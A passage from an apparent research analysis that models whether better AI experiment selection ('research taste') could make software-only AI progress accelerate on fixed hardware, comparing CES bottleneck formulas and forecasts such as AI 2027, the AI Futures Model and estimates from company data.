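| 0 | 2 | 1,023 years |
| 0.6 | 1.32 | 47 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years |
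| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 years |

With m at 1.2, the model predicts infinitely many doublings within 7.7 years. That can't happen, so m must eventually fall or β must rise.

The saving from selection compounds whenever m is above zero, but progress accelerates only if m exceeds β. If m is 0.6, taste is 64 times as high after ten doublings, yet the eleventh doubling takes 16 times as long as the first.

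Suppose instead that taste rises tenfold once and then stays there, so m is zero. The lab progresses ten times as fast at first, but its growth rate falls back to the old level once S has grown tenfold. If S would otherwise have taken a year to double, the lab reaches tenfold growth in about 11 months instead of nine years. It also keeps its lead, and after nine years S is 91 times its starting value, compared with 10 times without the gain.

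Throughput could also grow, because more efficient algorithms let a lab run more experiments on models of a given ability, as Forethought argues. If throughput grew as S^n, progress would accelerate when m + n exceeded β.

### How fast ideas get harder to find

Economists usually estimate β together with a second number, λ, which measures how much faster progress becomes when research inputs increase. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use the equation

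growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ,

where A is efficiency, I is research input and θ is a constant. If λ is below 1, doubling the input less than doubles the rate of progress, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The ratio λ/β is called the return to research. It equals the long-run growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of inputs, so researchers can estimate it without knowing λ and β separately.

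If better taste has the same effect as running more experiments, research input grows as S^m. Progress then accelerates when m × λ exceeds β, which is the same as m exceeding one divided by the return to research (λ/β).

The best data come from Stockfish, a chess program whose developers record how much each change improves its play. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* measures research input by the number of tests the developers ran, which makes it unusually relevant to experiment selection. Epoch AI estimates a return of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the m needed for acceleration is about 1.2, with a 95% range of roughly 0.9 to 1.9.

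| Field | Return to research (λ/β) | m needed for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| Four other kinds of software | Medians above 1 | Below 1 |
| US economy, published estimate | 0.32 | 3.1 |
| US economy, Epoch AI's replication | 0.25 | 4 |

The four other kinds of software are computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem solver. Epoch AI had only one average growth rate for each, and none of the four estimates is significantly different from 1.

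*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts the return for AI research as a whole at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. This depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. The paper lists estimates from 1.5 times a year, for the first stage of training on small models, to 10 times a year, for the whole training process. With research inputs still tripling, the lowest estimate would give a return of 0.37 and raise the m needed for acceleration to 2.7, while the highest would give a return of 2.1 and lower the m needed to 0.48.

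The threshold also depends on how taste enters the equation. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, cites a λ of about 0.4 for Stockfish, which implies a β of about 0.48. Running twice as many tests at once often means duplicating work or testing ideas before earlier results are in. Choosing better tests may avoid much of that waste. If taste multiplied the rate of progress directly, as in the simple model, the threshold for m in the Stockfish case would be only 0.48 instead of 1.2.

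All these estimates may be too optimistic for a lab with fixed hardware. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that researchers measured returns while compute was growing fast, so some apparent software gains may have depended on the extra compute. Epoch AI adds that better hardware may let researchers explore more complex ideas. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes from the Stockfish and other software estimates that accelerating growth is plausible but unproven.

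### How fast taste improves

Nobody has published a direct measurement of m in frontier AI research. The nearest evidence comes from TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn's test of how much compute a model needs to match human experts. They compared each model's compute efficiency with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Since December 2025, compute efficiency has doubled every 4.6 index points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 8.8), compared with every 15.7 points before then.

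Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the index rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of e, or about 4.5 points when it doubles. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so on fixed hardware it grows only as fast as S. Combining the two results gives an m of 4.5/4.6, or about 0.98, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.45. The earlier trend gives an m of only 0.29.

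Neither paper makes this calculation, and the interval leaves out any uncertainty in the 6.5 points. The calculation also assumes that better algorithms raise a model's capabilities in the same way as more training compute. Even so, the interval includes values on both sides of most of the software thresholds, so it doesn't show whether progress would accelerate.

Cunningham and colleagues measure AI progress in index points. With a return to research of 1, they find that AI progress can sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic staff have reported becoming about four times as productive with AI, which works out to roughly 9% per point since early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is probably too high, and they leave research taste for future work.

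The TasteVal trend would add about 15% per point to the value of experimental compute. If experiments made up half of a lab's research spending, that would raise its total research effort by about 7.5%. The other 7.5% would have to come from better AI researchers or other sources. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that a fully automated lab would pass the threshold under most plausible returns to smarter AI researchers. If a third of the lab's spending still went to people, it would pass only if those returns were high, and it would not pass at all if experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

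The TasteVal trend may overstate m. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models a problem and a clear score, so the test doesn't measure how well they choose problems. Models may be weaker at that, since they did worse than experienced researchers at judging the safety proposals compiled by Baig and colleagues. Jaffe and Sherburn also think recent gains came mainly from tuning and moderately difficult adaptations of known methods. Progress could slow once further gains require new ideas.

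Some of the improvement in taste may also have depended on growing compute and new training data, and a lab with fixed hardware would have less of both. But Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that companies may not yet be training models specifically for experimental taste. If so, m could rise when they start.

### Taste as a stock that wears out

TasteVal uses the same tasks for every model, so it can't show how taste loses value as research moves on. Sourbut treats taste as a stock that researchers add to by seeing how experiments turn out, first-hand or through papers and colleagues. The stock loses value because lessons from past experiments apply less well to new kinds of model.

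If taste comes mainly from experiments, improving it uses compute, which is what better taste is meant to save. A lab that has learned from 50,000 experiments and runs 10,000 more each year would need five years to double its experience, then ten years to double it again. For S to keep growing exponentially, taste would have to grow exponentially too. With a fixed number of experiments per year, that can happen only if the lab learns more from each one.

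The model can include this by making taste proportional to the lab's accumulated experience. In the long run, m then settles at β/2, so it always stays below β. If β is 1, each doubling of S takes about 1.41 times as long as the previous one.

Wear lowers taste but doesn't change this exponent. If half of the lab's experience became useless each time S doubled, taste at any given S would eventually be about 40% lower than if all of it stayed useful. But faster progress would give the lab less time to replace lost experience. If S doubled every month instead of every year, the lab would lose half of its old experience in a month instead of a year.

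AI systems have advantages over people in learning to choose experiments. They can pool the results of every experiment at a company, and once one copy has learned something, the company can give it to all the others. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* also suggests that AI systems could develop taste much faster than people.

Pooling experiment results is mostly a one-off gain. If a company runs 50,000 experiments a year and each researcher learns the results of 500, an AI system that learned from all of them would get 100 times as much experience per year as a researcher. If taste grew as the cube root of experience, the system's taste would be about 4.6 times as high as a researcher's. After that, it would still get only 50,000 new results a year. Reading every paper and textbook would also be a one-off gain, and Sourbut points out that wear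 limits how long it lasts.

A gain that repeats with each generation must come from learning more per experiment. If taste is proportional to experience, progress accelerates only when learning per experiment grows faster than S^β. Better extrapolation from small runs to large ones could help, because the lab would learn more from the same compute. Sourbut likewise thinks lasting improvement depends mainly on how efficiently a system learns taste from experiments.

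The best reply to Sourbut is that taste may not depend mainly on research experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn think the trend they measured may be a by-product of general improvements in the models. For example, training on mathematics and programming might teach a model to reason about experiments it has never seen. Its taste could then improve without a lab having to run thousands of ablations first.

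But a model probably can't get better at choosing experiments by practising on its own predictions alone. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes formal results in which models that train on their own output, with no outside signal, get worse. In mathematics and programming, a program can provide that signal by checking a proof or running code, without a large training run. But an experiment is usually needed to provide it for a claim about how a new method will affect a large model.

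### The ceiling on taste

The 1/p ceiling limits taste too. If 5% of ideas work and all insights are equally valuable, taste can't be more than 20 times as good as random choice. Finding insights that are more valuable raises the limit, but even the best idea improves S by a finite amount.

The AI Futures Model includes a limit of this kind. It assumes that, within the human range, each standard deviation of research skill above the median researcher multiplies taste by roughly the same factor. Beyond that range, the limit makes taste grow more slowly than exponentially. Without it, a system nine standard deviations above the median would have about 45 times the median researcher's taste, and nobody knows whether that is possible.

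A ceiling makes a compounding gain look more like a one-off gain. Suppose three labs start with the same taste and growth rate, β is 1, and taste can rise at most twentyfold. Lab C gets the full twentyfold gain at once. Lab D improves its taste with an m of 1.2 until it reaches the ceiling. Lab E's taste never changes, and its S initially takes a year to double.

| | Peak growth rate relative to the start | Growth rate when S has grown twentyfold | Time for S to grow twentyfold |
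|---|---|---|---|
| Lab C | 20 times | Same as at the start | 0.95 years |
| Lab D | 1.6 times | Same as at the start | 2.4 years |
| Lab E | 1 | One-twentieth of the starting rate | 19 years |

Lab D's growth accelerates until S is about 12 times its starting value, then slows. By the time S has grown twentyfold, Labs C and D have the same taste and the same growth rate. Lab C, with its large one-off gain, reaches twentyfold growth sooner.

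The ceiling allows much more progress if β is low. If β is 0.5, close to the value implied by the Stockfish data, a lab that reached the same twentyfold ceiling would keep its growth rate above the starting level until S had grown 400-fold.

Labs may also reach different limits in different kinds of research. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) notes a common view that AI agents find only the low-hanging fruit, and compares an agent to a robot that helps people pick apples. If that view is right, each agent gives a lab a one-time gain, and further gains depend on a better agent that can find harder improvements.

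Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of training than others, which could produce temporary "growth spurts". Code that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at most double in speed. Other improvements are limited because they affect only one part of the work. If training a model requires two stages that each use half the compute, a lab that improves only one stage can at most halve the total, even if it chooses its experiments perfectly.

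## How forecasts of software-only acceleration use the assumption

The simple model in the last section assumed that taste in choosing experiments multiplies everything else a lab does. Some forecasters instead treat better selection as extra research labour or as a way to get more from each unit of compute. On fixed hardware, the same tenfold improvement in selection can speed up progress by a factor of 2.8 or 10, depending on how the model treats selection.

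### Combining labour and compute

Economists often use the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula to describe how two inputs produce an output. With equal weights, the version for AI research is

speed of progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

K is compute and L is research labour, both scaled to equal 1 today. The parameter ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is 1, a lab could freely replace compute with labour. The lower ρ is, the more the lab needs both, and at very negative values the scarcer input determines how fast research progresses.

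When ρ is negative and compute is fixed, extra labour can speed up progress only up to a limit. As labour, L, grows, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches (½)^(1/ρ). For a ρ of −0.2, the limit is 2^5, or 32 times.

| ρ | Speedup from ten times the labour | Cap with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | None |

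The caps differ greatly, but the first tenfold increase in labour has a similar effect in most rows. A lab would therefore learn little about its cap by measuring its early gains from AI researchers.

### Where to put better selection

If a lab becomes ten times better at choosing experiments, a forecaster could count this as ten times more labour, ten times more compute, or ten times more total research output. The table uses a ρ of −0.2.

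| How the tenfold gain enters | Labour unchanged | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gain | 1 | 10 | 32 |
| As labour | 2.8 | 15 | 32 |
| As compute | 2.8 | 60 | 320 |
| As a multiplier of output | 10 | 104 | 320 |

The cap stays at 32 if better experiment selection counts as labour, but rises to 320 if it counts as compute. The compute and multiplier versions differ only while labour is scarce. A lab that needs a tenth as many experiments per insight also needs a tenth as much code for them, so the multiplier version describes that lab better. Once AI systems write all the code the lab could use, only the saving in compute matters.

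Under the labour version, a lab with unlimited researchers of ordinary judgement would be at its cap, so a perfect predictor would add nothing, even though most of the lab's experiments were still failing. The defence of this strange result is that unlimited researchers would think much harder about each experiment, so the cap already includes some of the benefit of good selection. A forecaster who sets a high cap for that reason and then multiplies by taste counts that benefit twice.

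### The case for weak bottlenecks

In a passage that Forethought quotes, Epoch AI applies the CES formula to AI research using an estimate from American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. It concludes that compute would stop a software-only acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold. Economic estimates of ρ run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the cap between roughly twofold and 100-fold.

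Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's reply, thinks these estimates overstate the bottleneck. Most of them measure what happens soon after a firm adds workers. Estimates over longer periods put ρ closer to zero, perhaps because firms invent methods that suit their new mix of inputs. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise research in days or weeks. The estimates also come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two, whereas AI could raise it by many powers of ten. They also describe the effect of having more workers, not smarter ones.

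A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are those near the size of the largest models, and that their number is fixed. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments has fallen over the past decade, because training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. He also argues that a lab needs only one good way around the bottleneck, such as learning from smaller runs or building better software around existing models.

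Davidson's main argument is that a cap below 10 is implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because abundant AI labour could generate better ideas, design better experiments and stop bad ones early. He therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, an estimate that in effect includes selection. But the improvements he cites are largely the gains from selection that sceptics dispute, so he assumes part of what he needs to show.

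He says that values within his range give similar forecasts until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But the formula gives noticeably different results sooner. With 1,000 times the labour, progress is 10 times faster at ρ = −0.2 and 32 times faster at ρ = 0. With 100,000 times the labour, it is 20 times faster at ρ = −0.2 and 316 times faster at ρ = 0.

Davidson gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute will grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. He calls the numbers very tentative. The estimate is wide partly because nobody has measured ρ for AI research over a range close to the one he needs.

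### Surveys and judgement in AI 2027

In AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI systems take over AI research within a few years. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated in *Takeoff Forecast* how quickly this could happen on fixed hardware. They guessed how long people alone would take to get from one level of AI ability to the next, then divided that time by how much AI would speed up the work.

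They estimated that AI systems as good as the best human researchers, but 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous, would make software progress 25 times faster. One of their methods builds this up in steps:

| Change | Effect on speed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Every researcher works 30 times faster | 7 times | Polls on compute, adjusted by judgement |
| 30 times as many researchers | 3 times | Brainstorming |
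| Everyone is as good as the best researcher | 2.5 times | Survey of eight researchers |
| Less variety among researchers | 0.28 to 0.95 times | Guess |

For the first step, they asked how fast progress would be if a lab had a tenth of its compute. The median answer from six AI safety researchers was 60% of the current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because research at leading companies uses more compute. In a separate Twitter poll with 185 responses, the estimated effect of ten times more compute was between 1.2 and 2 times.

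Even the adjusted figure of 40% implies a weaker bottleneck than the equal-weight formula, which gives at most 32% of the current speed with a tenth of the compute, for any ρ of zero or below. If the adjusted figure is right, compute should have less than half the weight.

The 2.5 comes from the survey that Forethought cites on the gap between a company's best and median researchers. The eight respondents, all friends of the forecasters, worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Their median guess for the gap was a factor of 6.25, which included a factor of 3.25 from choosing experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that starting from today's mix of researchers, instead of only median ones, would give about half of the 6.25-fold gain on a logarithmic scale, which is a factor of 2.5.

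Better selection therefore multiplies the whole speedup, possibly twice, because the estimate for 30 times as many researchers already includes more thought about which experiment to run next. The factor of 2.5 then adds the better judgement of the best researchers.

Kokotajlo and Lifland note that another method gave almost the same answer, 24 rather than 26. It started from Forethought's interviews with five researchers, whose direct estimates of the speedup averaged about 5, then doubled this to cover software alone and multiplied by the same 2.5. Both methods use that last factor, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. When the interviewees estimated each source of speedup separately, the product of their answers was about 14, nearly three times their direct estimate. As with the tuning programs, multiplying overlapping savings makes the total look larger.

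Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that, in more capable systems, experiment selection alone could improve at least 1,000-fold beyond the best humans. They see no sharp fall in returns among the best human researchers, and no reason to think people are close to the limit.

This is a very large gain in the best-of-n model. With lognormal values and a spread of 1, even a perfect predictor would have to rank about 200 billion ideas to find one worth 1,000 times a typical idea. With a spread of 2, about 2,000 ideas would be enough. The assumption therefore depends heavily on how much ideas vary in value, which the survey did not ask about. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

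### Taste as a multiplier in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project replaced this forecast in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model. The new model calculates experiment throughput from coding labour and experiment compute, using a CES formula with a median ρ of −0.155. It then multiplies throughput by taste to get total research effort. With compute fixed, the formula caps the gains from more coding labour, but this cap doesn't apply to gains from better taste.

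The model also reduces the value of working in parallel. It raises coding labour to the power of 0.5 and compute to the power of 0.65, so 1,000 times as many coders count as only 32 times as much labour. With equal weights on labour and compute, throughput would then rise 4.5-fold, compared with 13-fold without the penalty. Epoch AI has argued that limits on parallel work could delay a very fast acceleration. The model applies no such penalty to taste, which is another reason taste dominates once AI systems can do all the coding.

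The model gives a median researcher a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile a taste of 3.7, so taste rises by a factor of about 1.5 for each standard deviation of skill. A survey with 12 responses gave some support to using the same factor throughout the upper half of the human range. The model calculates a company's taste as the average over its researchers, with AI systems replacing the people they surpass. Since leading researchers often set the direction for everyone else, a simple average may understate how much a few researchers with excellent taste add.

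To estimate how fast AI taste improves, the developers looked at how quickly AI systems had passed through the human range on various other measures. With Eli Lifland's median settings, taste grows more slowly (m of about 0.25) than ideas get harder to find (β of about 0.32). If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last. Because the settings are uncertain, 38% of the simulations still showed acceleration from taste alone.

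This was a large revision. In the April 2025 forecast, each doubling took about 70% as long as the one before. Only 17% of the new model's simulations were that fast. Most of the change came from the new estimate of how quickly AI taste improves. A correction in January 2026 slowed the forecast progress slightly further.

Newer evidence could push the forecast the other way. The earlier TasteVal trend gave an m of 0.29, close to Lifland's median, but the trend since December 2025 gave 0.98. With an m of 0.98 and Lifland's β, each doubling would take about 62% as long as the last, though this estimate combines two uncertain numbers from different sources.

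Lifland forecasts faster progress than his model does. The model gave a 43% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within three years, and he raised it to 60%. One reason is that labs with abundant AI labour could move to research that needs less compute, a shift the model leaves out. The model also doesn't separate choosing better experiments from running each one with less compute.

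### Two opposite estimates from company data

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily compute and labour can replace each other at AI companies. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If companies can easily replace labour with compute, they should have responded by using much more compute per researcher.

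The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this response. If a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads companies to use about 20% more compute per employee, σ is about 2. Since σ = 1/(1 − ρ), a σ above 1 means there is no cap.

Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. With raw compute as the input, they estimated a σ of 2.58, which implies that enough labour could make up for a shortage of compute. When they instead used the number of near-frontier experiments (research compute divided by the compute for training the company's main models), they estimated a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour would be useless without more experiments.

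The difference comes from whether we count a company's compute spending as buying calculations or experiments near the size of the largest models. The price of a calculation fell, but the largest models grew so fast that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. The same spending therefore looks like a switch to a cheaper input if we count calculations, but like continued buying of a necessity as its price rises if we count experiments.

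The data can't show which description is right, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute and assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. The ratio comes from a report on OpenAI's spending in 2024, when final training runs apparently made up less than half of what the company called training.

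The first estimate is also fragile. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of compute. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1 and, with equal weights, would cap the speedup at a factor of about 325.

Neither estimate measures selection directly, because the model treats all labour as equally skilled. Its closest equivalent to better selection is x, the factor by which a lab can shrink an experiment and still learn as much from it. Whitfill and Wu hold x constant. In their model, better AI adds only labour, so if σ is below 1, a software-only explosion requires conditions under which progress would explode even with a fixed number of human researchers. They consider this fairly implausible. But if x rose as AI improved, a lab could run more useful experiments on the same hardware, and that hardware would no longer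 set a fixed limit.

### Experiments that could separate the assumptions

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that this debate needs experiments. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill, suggest that companies randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and compute, then compare their progress. Using AI labour in place of human labour could reduce the expense. More cheaply, companies could ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

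The same design could show where selection belongs in the CES formula if some teams also received a predictor that made them ten times better at choosing experiments. At a ρ of −0.2, the formula gives different predictions for teams with plenty of labour and teams with plenty of compute.

| How selection enters | Gain with ten times the labour | Gain with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| As labour | 2.2 times | 3.6 times |
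| As compute | 3.6 times | 2.2 times |
| As a multiplier of output | 10 times | 10 times |

Real predictors would produce smaller differences, and teams would need enough time to find several insights each. A large company could still run a useful version on problems with fast, reliable scoring.

### Measuring the whole loop

Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers instead of choosing a formula for labour and compute. The numbers are the return to research, the increase in research effort from each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the number of points gained when software efficiency grows by a factor of e. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product exceeds 1, and they estimate it at about 0.6. They conclude that feedback loops are not yet strong enough but appear to be getting stronger.

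The figure of 9% per point also depends on where the gains enter. It relies on the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic staff reported. If that gain applies only to labour, the equal-weight formula with a ρ of −0.2 converts it to a 1.9-fold gain in research speed. That is about 4% per point over the index's 16-point rise, which lowers the product to 0.26.

Adding the recent TasteVal trend as a multiplier of all research would bring the total to about 19% per point, above the 15% threshold, but the total would be only about 11.5% if the trend improved just the compute half of research. Both totals may be too high, since staff may have already counted help with choosing experiments in their fourfold estimate.

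Cunningham and colleagues also cite a direct comparison of research decisions at Anthropic. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made better choices than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. This supports their view that the loop is strengthening, but these percentages don't measure how much compute the better choices save.

Some limits would remain no matter how well a lab chose its experiments. Many past algorithmic improvements helped large training runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, a lab with fixed hardware could keep finding good ideas but gain little from them.

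### Selection as one task among many

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) divides research into many tasks that all have to be done. AI progress helps by increasing how many of the tasks AI systems can do, which he calls capability, and how much work they do on those tasks per unit of compute, which he calls efficiency. Progress has to wait for people to do the remaining tasks if capability lags, and a fixed stock of chips can't run enough AI researchers if efficiency lags.

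He estimates a return for capability and another for efficiency, meaning the number of doublings that follow from one doubling of cumulative research. Both must exceed 1 for an explosion. His estimates are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of his simulations. He stresses that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because he chose the inputs to cover the range of published evidence.

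Efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of simulations, and uncertainty about its growth rate mattered more than all the other inputs combined. Estimates of the return to software research also vary. Tadepalli quotes Ho and Whitfill's figures of 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision. If taste acts like extra research input, these returns would lower the m needed for acceleration to about 0.53 and 0.79.

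The model leaves out compute for experiments, which Tadepalli describes as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. It also leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste. An AI system that chooses research directions better than any person is represented in the model only as being more efficient at that task.

That makes selection much less powerful. Suppose choosing experiments is a tenth of all research tasks, and a lab moves its researchers to wherever they help most. With Tadepalli's main setting for how easily tasks substitute for each other (σ = 0.61), a tenfold improvement at choosing experiments would speed up research by 17%. Even if choosing well took no effort, the gain would be only 31%.

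This is reasonable for the time spent selecting experiments, but not for the effect of selection on other work. A lab that runs a badly chosen experiment also wastes the coding, compute and analysis that went into it. His 49% is therefore a forecast of what happens when AI systems replace research labour, and we can infer little from it about what better selection could add.

### One forecast with different selection assumptions

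One model shows how much these choices matter. Suppose AI systems do all of a lab's research on fixed hardware, and the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to software efficiency, S. Labour and compute have equal weights, ρ is −0.2, β is 0.5, and S would take a year to double at the starting rate. The number of experiments the lab can run doesn't rise with S.

The table shows how long S takes to grow 1,000-fold in two versions. In one, selection improves tenfold at the start and then stays constant. In the other, selection improves in proportion to S^0.6, so it is 63 times better by the end.

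| How selection enters | Years with a one-off tenfold gain | Final growth rate | Years with a compounding gain | Final growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gain | 15.5 | 0.33 | 15.5 | 0.33 |
| As labour | 8.5 | 0.49 | 9.1 | 0.60 |
| As compute | 3.6 | 1.9 | 4.4 | 6.6 |
| As a multiplier of output | 1.5 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 21 |

The growth rates are relative to the starting rate before any gain in selection. Over this period, where selection enters matters more than whether its gain compounds. Moving the one-off gain from labour to a multiplier shortens the forecast time by more than a factor of five, while replacing the one-off gain with the compounding gain always changes the time by less than a factor of two.

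The difference between one-off and compounding gains matters more later. When selection acts as compute or as a multiplier, the lab ends up growing several times faster with a compounding gain than with a one-off gain, and its growth keeps accelerating. When selection acts as labour, growth eventually slows in both versions because fixed compute still limits it.

If ρ were 0 instead of −0.2, the answer would be 3.2 years whether the one-off gain was counted as labour or as compute, and one year in the multiplier version.

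The multiplier version also assumes that better selection saves compute on every kind of run. If confirmation runs take 40% of research compute and selection can't reduce them, cutting exploratory runs tenfold would raise research output by a factor of only 2.2. The forecast for the one-off gain would then lengthen from 1.5 to 7.1 years.
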